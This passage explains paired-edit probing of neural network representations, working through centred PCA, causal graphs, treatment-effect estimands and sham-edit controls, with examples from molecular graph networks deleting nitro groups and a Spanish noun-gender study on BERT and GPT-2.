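Amini and colleagues adopted this centring from Bolukbasi and colleagues' method for removing gender bias from word embeddings.

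Subtracting the midpoint leaves the original at z − m = v/2 and the edited version at z' − m = −v/2. Every pair is now symmetric about the origin, and the mean of all the points is zero. Each pair contributes (v/2)(v/2)ᵀ twice, because the two minus signs cancel for the edited version. The covariance matrix is therefore

C = (1/2N) Σ 2 · (vᵢvᵢᵀ / 4) = (1/4N) Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ

For the three nitro pairs, the entries of Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ are easy to work out. The squares of the first coordinates add up to 4 + 2.25 + 6.25 = 12.5, the squares of the second to 0.5, and the products of the two to 1 − 0.75 + 0 = 0.25. Dividing by 4N = 12 gives

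C = (1/12) × [12.5, 0.25; 0.25, 0.5]

with a semicolon between the rows. The eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets are about 12.51 and 0.49, so the first component holds 12.51/13, or about 96%, of the variance. It points along (1, 0.02), almost exactly in the direction of the average difference.

This close match is common when agreement is high. The covariance matrix can also be written as

C = ¼ (v̄v̄ᵀ + S)

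where S is the covariance matrix of the difference vectors around their average. If v̄ is long compared with the scatter in any one direction, the v̄v̄ᵀ part dominates and the first component lies close to v̄.

A researcher can easily lose v̄ by accident, because standard PCA software subtracts the mean of its input. If the input is only the difference vectors, this removes v̄ and leaves just S, so the result describes how the pairs differ from each other. In the example, the first component would then hold 75% of the variance and lie at 45 degrees to the average difference. Including both members of each centred pair avoids this, because their mean is already zero.

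PCA also ignores the sign of a difference vector, since v and −v have the same vvᵀ. Suppose an edit changes the representation by (2, 0) in half the pairs and by (−2, 0) in the other half. The first component explains all the variance, but the average difference is zero, and the component does not separate originals from edited versions. A large first component is good evidence of a consistent effect only if the originals also fall on the same side of it. A plot or the mean pairwise cosine will show whether they do.

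### What centring removes

Centring removes the variation between molecules, so the 96% is a share of only the variation within pairs. It does not show that the nitro group is the main thing the representation encodes.

Suppose the midpoints of the three pairs are (0, 10), (6, −5) and (−6, −5). These positions did not affect any of the calculations above. Before centring, the total variance of the six points is about 75.1, of which 74 comes from the midpoints and 1.1 from the differences within pairs. The edit accounts for about 1.4% of the total. The first component of the uncentred points is close to vertical, nearly at right angles to the average difference.

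The uncentred points may not even show which molecules have the nitro group. Along the first coordinate, the original molecules, which have the group, lie at 1, 6.75 and −4.75, and their edited versions lie at −1, 5.25 and −7.25. Each original is to the right of its edited version, but no threshold on this coordinate or straight line in the plane separates the two sets. After centring, the originals lie at 1, 0.75 and 1.25 and the edited versions at −1, −0.75 and −1.25, so a threshold of zero separates them.

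Akhondzadeh and colleagues write that when the cosines are high on average, the hyperplane (a flat boundary) perpendicular to the shared direction can separate the original molecules from the edited ones. This is true after each pair is centred on its midpoint, at least when every difference vector points to the same side. In the uncentred space, the molecules must also vary little along that direction compared with the size of the edit's effect. A network that receives a new molecule has no edited partner with which to calculate a midpoint, so success on centred data does not show that later layers could read the property in the same way.

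Shuffling the example's partners, so that each original is paired with the next pair's edited version, leaves the average difference at (2, 0) but lowers the mean pairwise cosine from 0.92 to −0.46. The cosine falls because the consistent effect of the edit is small compared with the distances between the molecules.

### Nitro and amide groups in molecular networks

Akhondzadeh and colleagues applied these measures to six networks trained on PCQM4Mv2 to predict each molecule's HOMO-LUMO gap, the energy difference between its highest occupied and lowest unoccupied orbitals. None was trained to detect functional groups. GCN and GIN use message passing, while Graphormer, GRPE, GraphGPS and TokenGT are graph transformers or draw on transformer designs.

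The main results concern the nitro group in GCN and GraphGPS, which the researchers chose to represent the two families. They deleted the group from molecules that contained it and compared the representations of each pair. In both networks:

- the first principal component of the centred representations separated the molecules with a nitro group from their edited versions
- that component held more than half of the total centred variance
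- the difference vectors were highly aligned with one another and with their average
- a linear probe trained on the pairs reached an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect

The amide results were similar, and in one plotted example a single component again separated the two sets. In most of the six networks, but not all, the top two components were enough to identify the nitro or amide group reliably.

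Unlike the PCA, the AUC shows how well the nitro group can be detected without using the pairing. The researchers trained this probe on the molecules as an ordinary dataset, so it had no midpoints to use. Its score of 0.99 therefore suggests that the nitro group is readable despite the variation between molecules, unlike in the two-dimensional example. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the probe has much more room to choose a direction at an angle to the average difference, avoiding the directions in which molecules vary most.

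The score was also higher than with ordinary linear probing. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to balanced classes, since half the molecules in a set of pairs contain the group by construction, while molecules with a given group may be rare in a random sample. This is plausible, but the two classes also match in most other respects, because the molecules without a nitro group are edited copies of the ones with it. Training a probe on equal numbers of ordinary molecules with and without the group would separate these explanations. The two kinds of probing mostly ranked the models and properties in the same way, which suggests that using pairs did not overturn the conclusions of ordinary probing.

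Training's contribution to the aligned directions is less clear. In ordinary probing, probes detected functional groups and similar substructures about as well in untrained networks as in trained ones. The average AUC was 0.905 for an untrained GCN and 0.925 for a trained one. For GraphGPS, it was 0.981 before training and 0.971 after. Deleting a nitro group also changes the input in nearly the same way each time, so the input features and the architecture could explain much of the high agreement in a trained network.

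The Spanish study did include this comparison. Amini and colleagues ran the centred PCA on nouns in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word, with random vectors and networks with random weights as baselines. The first component explained close to 20% of the centred variance for gender and number in BERT and RoBERTa. In GPT-2, the first one or two components explained more than half. The baselines did not account for these results. In every case the first component had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the average difference.

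In BERT, the first component explained only 20% of the variance, compared with more than half for molecules, but it still separated most of the masculine nouns from the feminine ones, and the singular from the plural, in a sample of 20 pairs. The other 80% was spread over many directions. The share of variance depends on everything else the edit changes in the representation, so a property can have a clear and consistent effect even when the share is low.

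## How paired edits differ from correlational probes

The average difference over edited pairs is a difference between two means. A similar difference can be computed without editing, by subtracting the mean representation of ordinary molecules that lack a nitro group from the mean representation of those that have one. But the ordinary molecules that lack the group may also be smaller or have fewer rings, whereas in edited pairs the molecules without the group are copies of the molecules with the group, edited to remove it.

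*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes linear probing as one of the simplest and most widely used ways to extract concepts from language models. A linear probe trained on ordinary data has the same weakness as the ordinary comparison. For example, a probe for parts of speech might rely on how frequent each word is, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. Causal graphs can show exactly when this happens and what an edit must do to prevent it.

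### Causal graphs and backdoor paths

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use one with these nodes for molecules:

- E, the environment, meaning the background conditions that shape which molecules appear in the data, such as the collection a molecule comes from
- F, the functional group, which is 1 if the molecule has it and 0 if not
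- R, the remaining structure
- M, the complete molecule
- z, the representation

Arrows run from E to F and R, from F and R to M, and from M to z. The graph also has a node for the predicted label, which is irrelevant here.

The environment is a confounder because it influences both the group and the rest of the molecule. For example, amides and aromatic rings are both more common in the fat-solubility set than in PCQM4Mv2. Suppose the two features are unrelated within each collection, and a researcher mixes the collections in equal parts. In the mixture, about 92% of molecules with an amide have an aromatic ring, compared with 77% of those without an amide. The features are correlated, even though neither influences the other, because a molecule with an amide is more likely to come from the fat-solubility set, where nearly every molecule has an aromatic ring.

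The group's own effect on the representation follows the arrows, F → M → z. The correlation follows a different route:

F ← E → R → M → z

This is a backdoor path, a path between F and z that begins with an arrow pointing into F. Someone who observes F = 1 learns something about E, and therefore about R and then z, even if the network ignores the group completely.

Causal inference uses separate notation for observing a value and setting it. The distribution of representations among molecules that happen to have the group is written p(z | F = 1), while p(z | do(F = 1)) is the distribution that would result if someone gave every molecule the group, whatever its environment. The do-operator deletes the arrows into F and keeps all the others. Deleting the arrow from E to F removes the backdoor path, so any remaining association between F and z comes from the group.

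A researcher can also close a backdoor path without intervening, by comparing only molecules that match on a variable along it. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, covers the choice of such variables under the heading of the back-door criterion. In the molecular graph, matching on R is enough:

p(z | do(F = f)) = Σᵣ p(z | F = f, R = r) p(R = r)

But R is everything in the molecule apart from the group, and two ordinary molecules rarely match on all of that. The matched molecular pairs that chemists collect come closest, but they exist only where somebody has made both compounds. Matching on size or the number of rings is much easier but leaves every other difference in place. A clean edit keeps all of R constant, including features nobody thought to measure.

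### The argument, premise by premise

The case for editing depends on the following premises, not all of which are equally safe.

1. **The graph is right.** The environment explains any correlation between the group and the remaining structure, and neither influences the other. This is an assumption, and real chemistry strains it. A nitro group on a benzene ring affects where the next group is likely to attach, so F can influence R directly. An edit still gives a meaningful answer in that case, but the answer is the effect of the group with the rest of the molecule held fixed. It leaves out whatever the group would have changed elsewhere.
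2. **The group and the remaining structure can vary separately.** This is an assumption about how to divide up a molecule. It is reasonable for a nitro group at the edge of a ring, but not for the benzene ring in aniline.
3. **The edit changes F and leaves R as it was.** This is also an assumption, and most of the practical trouble starts here, since deleting a group makes the molecule smaller as well.
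4. **The network computes z from the molecule alone.** This is true by construction. The weights are frozen, both members of a pair go through the same computation, and the environment has no other route to z.

If all four hold, a pair shares the same remaining structure r. Write h(F, R) for the representation of a molecule made up of F and R. The difference vector is then

z − z' = h(1, r) − h(0, r)

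The rest of the molecule is the same in both terms, so a correlation between it and the group cannot produce the difference. Large molecules may have been more likely to have the group in the environment, but each one now appears once with the group and once without it.

Averaging the difference vectors also requires assuming that the edited molecules are representative of the molecules the conclusion is about. Akhondzadeh and colleagues write that their causal model relies on strong assumptions, and they do not argue that it describes how the data really arose.

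### A network with one number

A toy case shows how large the error can be. Suppose the representation is a single number, z = F + 2R, where F marks whether a molecule has the group and R is now just the molecule's size. Molecules with the group have an average size of 1.0, and those without it average 0.2.

Among unedited molecules, the mean of z is 1 + 2 × 1.0 = 3.0 with the group and 0 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 without it. The difference is 2.6. Removing the group from a molecule of size r, and changing nothing else, gives

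(1 + 2r) − (0 + 2r) = 1

The answer is 1 for every molecule. The other 1.6 in the ordinary comparison is the gap in average size (1.0 − 0.2) multiplied by the network's weight on size (2).

Collecting more molecules does not remove the bias. If sizes have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, the standard error falls from about 0.14 with 100 molecules per class to about 0.014 with 10,000, but the estimate still converges to the incorrect value of 2.6.

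The ordinary comparison can mislead in other ways if the network weights its inputs differently:

| Network | Difference between unedited classes | Effect of editing the group alone |
|---|---|---|
| z = F + 2R | 2.6 | 1 |
| z = 2R | 1.6 | 0 |
| z = F − 2R | −0.6 | 1 |

The network z = 2R does not use the group, yet a probe would appear to detect it. If sizes follow a bell curve, a threshold at z = 1.2 correctly classifies about 79% of a balanced sample of unedited molecules. On edited pairs, no probe could do better than 50%, because both members of a pair have the same z. With z = F − 2R, the ordinary comparison gives the wrong sign for the group's effect.

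Correlation causes similar trouble when researchers try to erase a property from a representation. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a language with only two verb forms, "goes" (70% of uses) and "walk" (30%). The representation has two axes, one for whether the verb is singular or plural and one for which verb it is. After the number axis is erased, the verb axis still carries all 0.88 bits of information about number, because "go" is always singular in this language and "walk" is always plural. Removing every trace of number would therefore require erasing the verb as well, even though the number axis seems like the right one to erase.

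Guerner and colleagues deal with this by intervening on the representation instead of the sentence. They split each vector into a part for the property and a remainder, then combine the property part from one context with the remainder from another, as if the two were independent. This avoids the need for an edited sentence, but the researchers must first find the property part using a method that is itself correlational, and the recombined vectors may not match any real sentence. In their experiments, a single dimension was enough to control whether GPT-2 and Llama 2 produced singular or plural verbs in English. The same approach did not work for grammatical gender in French.

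Some evidence of how often correlated features mislead researchers comes from neuroscience. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) introduces BrainTRACE, a system for finding brain regions that represent a visual concept. It assembles images of the concept, edited copies with the concept removed, and images of things that often appear alongside it. A model predicts the brain's response to each image, and the system then searches for regions that respond more to the concept than to the alternatives. Without the edited images and other controls, a large fraction of the regions identified would have been false positives. The researchers validated the candidate regions on measured brain scans as well as predicted ones. The false positive rate for neural networks could be quite different, but mistaking a correlated feature for the concept itself is the same error in both settings.

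### Individual effects and averages

The toy network responds to the group equally in every molecule, so there is only one effect to estimate. Real networks may respond differently from one molecule to the next, and then "the effect of the group" could refer to several quantities. For molecule i, let zᵢ(1) be its representation with the group and zᵢ(0) its representation without. Then:

- the individual effect is δᵢ = zᵢ(1) − zᵢ(0)
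- the average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of δᵢ over all molecules
- the effect among the treated (ATT) is the mean of δᵢ over molecules that naturally have the group
- the effect among the untreated (ATU) is the mean of δᵢ over molecules that naturally lack it

These terms come from medicine and economics, where researchers cannot observe a treatment's effect on an individual, because a patient either takes the aspirin or doesn't. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Randomised trials can estimate the average effect because they make the treated and untreated groups alike on average, but they cannot show what would have happened to a particular patient otherwise.

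A network can process both versions of a molecule, so if the edit is clean, the difference vector is the individual effect and does not need to be estimated. Processing one molecule does not affect another's representation, which avoids the spillovers that complicate social experiments. The framework also assumes that every unit gets the same dose of the treatment, but molecules can violate this. For example, deleting both nitro groups from a molecule is a larger dose than deleting one.

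Causal Inference: The Mixtape splits the ordinary difference between two group means into three parts:

difference in means = ATE + selection bias + (1 − π)(ATT − ATU)

Here π is the share of units that have the treatment. Selection bias is the difference that would exist between the two groups if neither had the treatment. In the toy case, this bias is 2 × 1.0 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6. The final term is zero because the effect is the same for every unit, so 2.6 = 1 + 1.6 + 0.

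Now let the group have a stronger effect in larger molecules, with z = F + 2R + F × R. The individual effect becomes 1 + R, which averages 2.0 among molecules with the group and 1.2 among those without. If 14% of molecules have the group, like amides in PCQM4Mv2, the average over all molecules is

0.14 × 2.0 + 0.86 × 1.2 ≈ 1.31

The ordinary comparison gives 3.6, the sum of the ATE (1.31), selection bias (1.6) and a term from the difference between the ATT and the ATU (0.69). Perfect edits would give 2.0 if the researcher edited only molecules that started with the group, and 1.31 if they edited a random sample of all molecules, adding the group where it was missing.

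In the molecular study, Akhondzadeh and colleagues start from molecules that contain the nitro group and delete it, so their average difference estimates the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), although they call it the average treatment effect (ATE). The two can differ widely. In the textbook's example, a doctor with perfect foresight gives each of ten cancer patients whichever of surgery and chemotherapy will keep them alive longer. Compared with chemotherapy, surgery adds an average of 4.4 years for the patients who get it and would shorten the others' lives by an average of 3.2 years, so the ATT is 4.4 years and the ATE is only 0.6. There is no obvious reason to expect such a large gap for molecules, because chemists do not decide where to put nitro groups by looking at a network's representations, but molecules with nitro groups may still be unusual in ways that affect the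 network's response.

For many purposes the ATT is more useful than the ATE. A researcher who wants to know whether a network detects the nitro groups it actually encounters has little need to know the effect of adding one to every molecule in a database. Adding a group is also less well defined than deleting one. Toluene, a benzene ring with a methyl group, has four distinct places where a nitro group could replace a hydrogen, and each gives a different edited molecule. Averaging over these four or choosing one at random would be part of how the ATE is defined.

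### The naive and paired estimators

The Spanish study avoids this limitation because it edits nouns from masculine to feminine and from feminine to masculine. The average therefore covers all the animate nouns the algorithm could edit.

Amini and colleagues compare two estimators of the effect of gender. The naive estimator uses only original sentences:

naive = (1/|S_m|) Σ h(s) over s in S_m − (1/|S_f|) Σ h(s) over s in S_f

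S_m and S_f are the sets of sentences whose focus noun is masculine or feminine, |S_m| and |S_f| are the numbers of sentences in them, and h(s) is the representation under study, such as that of the noun. The paired estimator is the average difference over edited pairs:

paired = (1/N) Σ [h(s_m) − h(s_f)]

Here s_m and s_f are the masculine and feminine versions of the same sentence.

To see why the naive estimator is biased, let r stand for everything in the sentence apart from the gender, including the noun's dictionary entry. With enough data, the two estimators approach:

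naive: Σᵣ h(m, r) p(r | m) − Σᵣ h(f, r) p(r | f)

paired: Σᵣ [h(m, r) − h(f, r)] p(r)

The naive estimator weights the masculine and feminine representations by different distributions of r, the rest of the sentence. If the masculine nouns in a corpus often refer to engineers and the feminine ones often refer to nurses, part of the result is the difference between engineering sentences and nursing sentences. The paired estimator applies the same weights to both genders, so this difference cancels. The two estimators agree if r has the same distribution for both genders, meaning that gender is not confounded with the rest of the sentence.

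Applying the naive formula to the original sentences and all their edited copies together gives the same result as the paired estimator. In that combined corpus, every engineer appears once as a man and once as a woman, which removes the bias without changing the formula.

### What the Spanish study found

The average paired differences from the study's two corpora pointed in similar directions, so the estimated direction is less likely to reflect the particular mix of topics in one corpus. This agreement is weaker evidence that the edits changed only the intended property, because the same algorithm edited both corpora and would have made the same kinds of mistake in each.

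Confounding is unlikely to explain the low similarity between these averages and the ones from templates, because each template sentence also appears in both versions and everything outside the edited words cancels. The translated templates may have contained errors, or the effect of gender may depend on the rest of the sentence. In the second case, a narrow set of templates would produce a different average even with perfect edits, and a direction estimated from templates may be a poor guide to how a network handles ordinary text.

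The first principal component almost perfectly matches the paired average, which supports using the average as a summary because it means that no unrelated direction varied more within the pairs. The match does not show whether the edits changed only the intended property, because both results come from the same pairs. If the algorithm had made the same unwanted change in every sentence, that change would have affected both.

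The gender probes that fell from above 90% accuracy to about 60% on data with edited copies used representations of whole sentences. The drop does not show that the networks fail to encode gender, because the representations of the nouns themselves mostly separated by gender. Whole-sentence vectors may hold little information about the gender of any one noun.

Amini and colleagues also used their masked-word test to compare how well each estimator reproduces the effect of a real edit on the model's predictions. Shifting the representation by the paired average gave a closer match than shifting it by the naive difference for gender, but was not clearly better for number.

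According to the formulas, the naive estimator is wrong only to the extent that the rest of the sentence differs between the two values of the property. Many nouns appear in much the same contexts in the singular and the plural, whereas a person's gender is more closely tied to the profession and the topic. If so, the two estimators should nearly coincide for number. Nobody has shown that this explains the result, and the test would also miss any bias in directions that have no influence on the predicted words. Still, editing is probably more useful for some properties than for others, so it makes sense to calculate both estimates and compare them. The difference also matters in applications such as the study's investigation of gender bias in adjectives, where a direction contaminated by topic could make an adjective look gendered because of the subjects it usually describes.

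### What correlational probes still do better

A correlational probe needs only labelled inputs, so it can cover properties that nobody can edit. For example, a molecule's woody smell doesn't come from any one atom or bond that could be deleted. Akhondzadeh and colleagues still trained probes for 32 smells on the representations of their six networks. The average AUC was between 0.79 and 0.86, compared with 0.59 for the sum of the raw input features.

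Probes could also partly predict asphericity, a measure of how far a molecule's three-dimensional shape departs from a sphere, even though the networks had received only the graph of atoms and bonds, with no coordinates. Probes on the representations of GRPE explained 49% of the variance in asphericity, compared with 15% for probes on the raw features. A researcher could make a molecule less spherical only by moving or replacing atoms, which would change many other things. Like other correlational probes, these may detect something correlated with the smell or the shape, but they are often the only realistic test for such properties.

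Correlational probes also take less work to run at scale. The same 120,000 molecules can be used to probe for every substructure that software can detect, while paired probing needs new edits and checks for each property. This makes it practical to probe every layer throughout training. In GCN and GraphGPS, Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that information about functional groups rose sharply at the first layer and slowly declined towards the last, perhaps because the final layers specialise in the task the network was trained for.

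An ordinary probe uses natural inputs, which suits the question of what someone could predict from the representation z in ordinary data. A correlation with size helps with that prediction, and a later layer of the network could use it just as the probe does, so it is not a bias for this purpose. One measure of this predictability is Bayesian mutual information, which estimates how much an observer with limited data could learn about the property from the representation. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues used it, GIN did surprisingly well with 100 or 1,000 molecules, but then levelled off while the other networks continued to improve. Paired edits measure how far and in what direction the representation changes, so they would not show how much data an observer needs.

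Researchers can also combine the two methods. To study how functional groups affect smell, Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained a probe to predict smells from a network's representations. They then took molecules with a given smell and functional group, deleted the group, and measured how much the probe's prediction changed. They repeated this for 30 groups and 16 smells, subtracting the average across groups to account for the general effect of removing any part of a molecule. The results were noisy, but the researchers single out links between ketones and the smell of apple and between sulfides and sweetness. The second link is a little surprising because sulfides are better known for smelling of cabbage or garlic.

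They describe these results as causal effects on smell, but the edit changes only the probe's prediction, and the probe was trained on unedited molecules. If ketones tend to occur in apple-scented molecules without contributing to the scent, the probe could still learn to associate them with it, and deleting the ketone would lower the probe's prediction of apple scent.

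## Edits that change more than the intended property

A paired edit isolates a property only if it leaves the rest of the input alone, and deleting a functional group rarely does. Turning nitrobenzene into benzene changes all of these:

| | Nitrobenzene | Benzene |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy atoms | 9 | 6 |
| Molecular weight | 123 | 78 |
| SMILES tokens | 14 | 8 |
| Dipole moment, in debye | about 4.2 | 0 |

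The dipole moment measures how unevenly charge is spread across a molecule, so the last row shows that the edit turns a polar molecule into a non-polar one. An off-target change is anything an edit alters besides the intended property. A network that only counted atoms would still represent nitrobenzene and benzene differently.

The toy network from the previous section, z = F + 2R, shows how this biases the result. Suppose that removing the group also lowers the molecule's size R by 0.3. For a molecule of size r, the pair now gives

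(1 + 2r) − (0 + 2(r − 0.3)) = 1.6

Every pair gives a difference of exactly 1.6, of which 1 is the group's own effect and 0.6 comes from the lost size. Because the difference vectors are identical, collecting more pairs would not change the result. For the network z = 2R, which ignores the group, the measured effect is 0.6, but the correct value is 0.

Editing is still more accurate than the ordinary comparison, which gave 2.6, because the edit reduces a molecule's size by only 0.3, whereas molecules with and without the group differ in size by 0.8 on average. If those average sizes were equal, only the ordinary comparison would be correct.

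### Fat-hand interventions

Philosophers of causation call an intervention that directly affects variables besides its target a fat-hand intervention, as if the experimenter's hand were too big to turn one dial without moving the next. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, define an intervention on a variable X more strictly, as something that directly causes X "and only X".

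In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines argues that when an intervention changes more than its target, the damage to the inference depends on what else it affects. Suppose a researcher intervenes on X to find its effect on Y. If the intervention also changes a third variable Z, which affects Y, the researcher can still check whether X and Y are associated among cases with the same Z. If the intervention also acts on Y directly, there is no such variable to hold fixed, and the inference fails.

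Unlike a drug, which can affect a patient by routes that nobody knows about, an edit can affect a representation only through the input, which the researcher can inspect in full. Every off-target change is therefore measurable in principle, but one that nobody thinks to measure is as harmful in practice as a direct effect on Y.

Deleting one nitro group always removes exactly three heavy atoms, so the differences between such pairs cannot alone show how much of the 1.6 is due to the group and how much to the loss of atoms. Separating the two effects requires other edits that change only the group or only the number of heavy atoms.

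### Ambiguous edits and pure insertion

Removing a nitro group is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify what should replace the group. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate the problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with an invented example about cholesterol. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. At a medium total, the probability of heart disease is 0.8 for a person with high LDL and low HDL, and 0.1 for a person with low LDL and high HDL. The example's other probabilities imply a rate of about 0.48 in the whole population, so setting total cholesterol to medium could raise the risk or lower it.

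A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity. It would produce one number, which would depend on how the trial's drug or diet changed the two components. The effect would be well defined if every way of reaching the medium total led to the same risk.

Many different atoms or groups can replace a nitro group, and the measured difference depends on which one is used. In the toy network, the difference is 1.6 when the replacement is hydrogen, 1 when it is something of equal size, and 0.6 when it is something that raises the size by 0.2. If several replacements produced nearly the same difference vector in a real network, a researcher could reasonably speak of the effect of removing the group. Otherwise, the description needs to name the replacement, as in "the effect of nitro compared with hydrogen".

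Brain imaging faced a related difficulty. To locate a mental process, researchers used to scan people during two tasks, only one of which required that process, and subtract one scan from the other. This assumes pure insertion, meaning that adding the process leaves the others unchanged. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes it as the idea that separable mental processes exist and, to a first approximation, do not influence one another.

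In *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction* (1996), Friston, Price and colleagues argued that adding one mental process can change how the brain responds to another. They varied object recognition and name retrieval separately. Recognising objects activated the inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, and this response changed greatly when people also had to retrieve the objects' names. Name retrieval did not activate the area by itself, so researchers who tested only name retrieval would have concluded that the area played no part in it.

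If an edit removes a chemical group and also shrinks the molecule, a researcher might try to isolate the effect of removing the group by subtracting the effect of shrinking. This is risky with neural networks because it works only if shrinking changes the representation in the same way with and without the group.

### What counts as part of the group

The lost atoms are arguably not off-target, because losing a nitro group means losing a nitrogen and two oxygens. *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms* (2015) uses fat-handed interventions to explain how a whole relates to its parts. One intervention changes both at once, so the whole doesn't have to cause the change in the parts.

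There is a practical way to decide, which is to look for a molecule that lacks the group but keeps the quantity in question. If one exists, the quantity can be separated from the group:

- **Size.** Cumene, a benzene ring with an isopropyl group, has nine heavy atoms, like nitrobenzene.
- **Overall polarity.** Benzonitrile, a benzene ring with a carbon triple-bonded to nitrogen, has almost the same dipole moment as nitrobenzene.
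- **Atom counts.** Nitromethane and methyl nitrite are isomers, meaning that they contain the same atoms joined in different ways. Both have one carbon, three hydrogens, one nitrogen and two oxygens.

Methyl nitrite even has a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens, but one of the oxygens sits between the nitrogen and the carbon. No edit can preserve the nitro pattern itself, which is a carbon bonded to a nitrogen that also carries two oxygens.

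No single partner molecule can test for everything. Comparing nitrobenzene with cumene tests whether the network is responding to more than size, while comparing it with benzonitrile is a much harder test of whether the network distinguishes a nitro group from another strongly polar group. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* distinguishes two sources of ambiguity that need different remedies: sometimes the effect of interest is itself poorly defined, and sometimes the effect is clear but the intervention is a poor way to identify it. A researcher who has not decided whether polarity is part of the property being studied has the first problem, which better edits will not solve.

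### Sham edits, replacements and isomers

The main controls remove different off-target changes, and each leaves something behind:

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sham edit | The effect of losing any fragment of that size | Other differences between the two fragments, such as polarity |
| Same-size replacement | The change in heavy atoms | The properties of the new group |
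| Isomer swap | All changes in atom counts and weight | Changes in bonding and polarity, and the new group |
| Subtracting the mean effect of all deletions | Whatever every deletion has in common | Differences in size between groups |
| Regression on measured confounders | The fitted effect of what was measured | Anything unmeasured or badly modelled |
| Rewriting twice | Changes that the rewriter makes in both directions | Changes that depend on the direction |

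A sham edit is similar in size and kind to the real edit but leaves the property unchanged. For example, the property might be whether a molecule contains a nitro group, and the input might be a benzene ring with a nitro group and an isopropyl group attached. The real edit replaces the nitro group with a hydrogen, leaving cumene, while the sham edit replaces the isopropyl group with a hydrogen, leaving nitrobenzene. Both edits remove three heavy atoms.

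The two difference vectors start from the same representation z, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

(z − z'_real) − (z − z'_sham) = z'_sham − z'_real

The result is the representation of nitrobenzene minus that of cumene, which is the same difference that replacing cumene's isopropyl group with a nitro group would give. Subtracting a sham edit and making a same-size replacement are therefore the same control when the edits start from the same molecule. The two molecules also have similar weights (123 and 120) and SMILES lengths (14 and 13 tokens), but they differ in polarity.

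Reporting the sham edits separately is still useful. If they move the representation nearly as far as the real edits, and in nearly the same direction, most of the measured change comes from deleting something rather than deleting a nitro group specifically. The real pairs alone would not show this, even if their directions agreed closely.

Pure insertion fails in a version of the toy network where the group matters more in larger molecules, z = F + 2R + F × R. For a molecule of size 1, the real edit lowers z from 4 to 1.4, a change of 2.6. A sham edit that only lowers the size to 0.7 changes z by 0.9. Subtracting gives 1.7, which correctly measures the group's effect in a molecule of size 0.7, but removing the group alone from the original molecule would have changed z by 2. A sham edit on the same molecule without its group would change z by 0.6, and subtracting that from 2.6 gives the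 2. Researchers can run both kinds of sham edit to see whether size and group interact.

Isomer swaps give a stricter test of whether a network is only counting atoms. Ethanol and dimethyl ether each have two carbons, six hydrogens and one oxygen, and their SMILES strings, `CCO` and `COC`, contain the same characters in a different order. Molecular weight, string length and token counts therefore cannot explain a difference between their representations. Nitromethane and methyl nitrite are also isomers, but `C[N+](=O)[O-]` has seven tokens and `CON=O` has five, so a language model could still be responding to length or to the charged atoms.

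Isomers can also behave very differently. Ethanol boils at about 78 °C and its isomer dimethyl ether at about −24 °C, because ethanol molecules form hydrogen bonds with each other. An isomer swap therefore cannot separate the hydroxyl group from its polarity or its capacity for hydrogen bonding. The swap also introduces a new group, which may be very rare in the network's training data.

In a sentence, a researcher could keep *programador* masculine and replace *talentoso* with another masculine adjective. If the noun's representation moved about as far as it does after a gender edit, much of the gender result could reflect the noun's sensitivity to any change in the surrounding words.

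### Subtracting the average deletion

In the molecular study's smell experiment, Akhondzadeh and colleagues subtracted the average effect of all 30 deletions, which is the nearest thing in the study to a sham control. This is a reasonable correction for a noisy experiment, but it doesn't account for differences in the size of the deleted groups. Suppose three groups have no effect of their own, and the change in the prediction depends only on the size of the deleted group. The changes might be 0.2, 0.6 and 1.6, with an average of 0.8. After subtraction they become −0.6, −0.2 and 0.8, so the largest group seems to promote the smell and the other two seem to suppress it.

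The subtraction also forces the values for each smell to add up to zero, so some would be negative even if all 30 groups strengthened the smell. A positive value therefore means only that deleting the group lowered the prediction more than the average deletion did. Comparing each group only with others of the same size would be safer but would leave fewer groups in each comparison.

### Adjusting for what can be measured

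Regression can adjust for off-target changes without any new edits. *Molecules Meet Language* (Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues, 2026), a study of correlational probes, illustrates how much this can matter. The researchers trained networks to compress each of about 794,000 SELFIES strings into a vector and reconstruct the string from it. SELFIES is an alternative to SMILES in which every string decodes to a valid molecule.

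The vectors strongly encoded simple facts about the string, including its length, the number of tokens that mark branches and rings, and how varied the tokens were. These facts are closely tied to the molecule's chemical properties. String length had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the number of heavy atoms and 0.946 with molecular weight, where 1 would mean that both measures put the molecules in the same order.

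To adjust for this, Elabid and colleagues predicted each chemical property from the four string measures, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on what was left. The table gives R², the share of variance the probe explained, for a simple version of the network and the best one.

| Property | Simple network, before → after | Best network, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heavy atoms | 0.96 → 0.38 | 0.98 → 0.66 |
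| Share of carbons with only single bonds | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.90 → 0.83 |

A probe for heavy atoms can get much of its score from string length, while the score for the share of single-bonded carbons barely changes after adjusting for string length. The adjusted scores are fractions of the variance that remains once string length is known. Very little remains for heavy atoms, so their adjusted score of 0.66 corresponds to only a small fraction of the total variance.

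Before the adjustment, the probes' directions were much more closely aligned with the directions for the string measures than random directions would be. The adjustment weakened this alignment, but it remained above the random level. The researchers call their list of confounders minimal and suggest adding graph size, functional groups and the molecule's overall framework.

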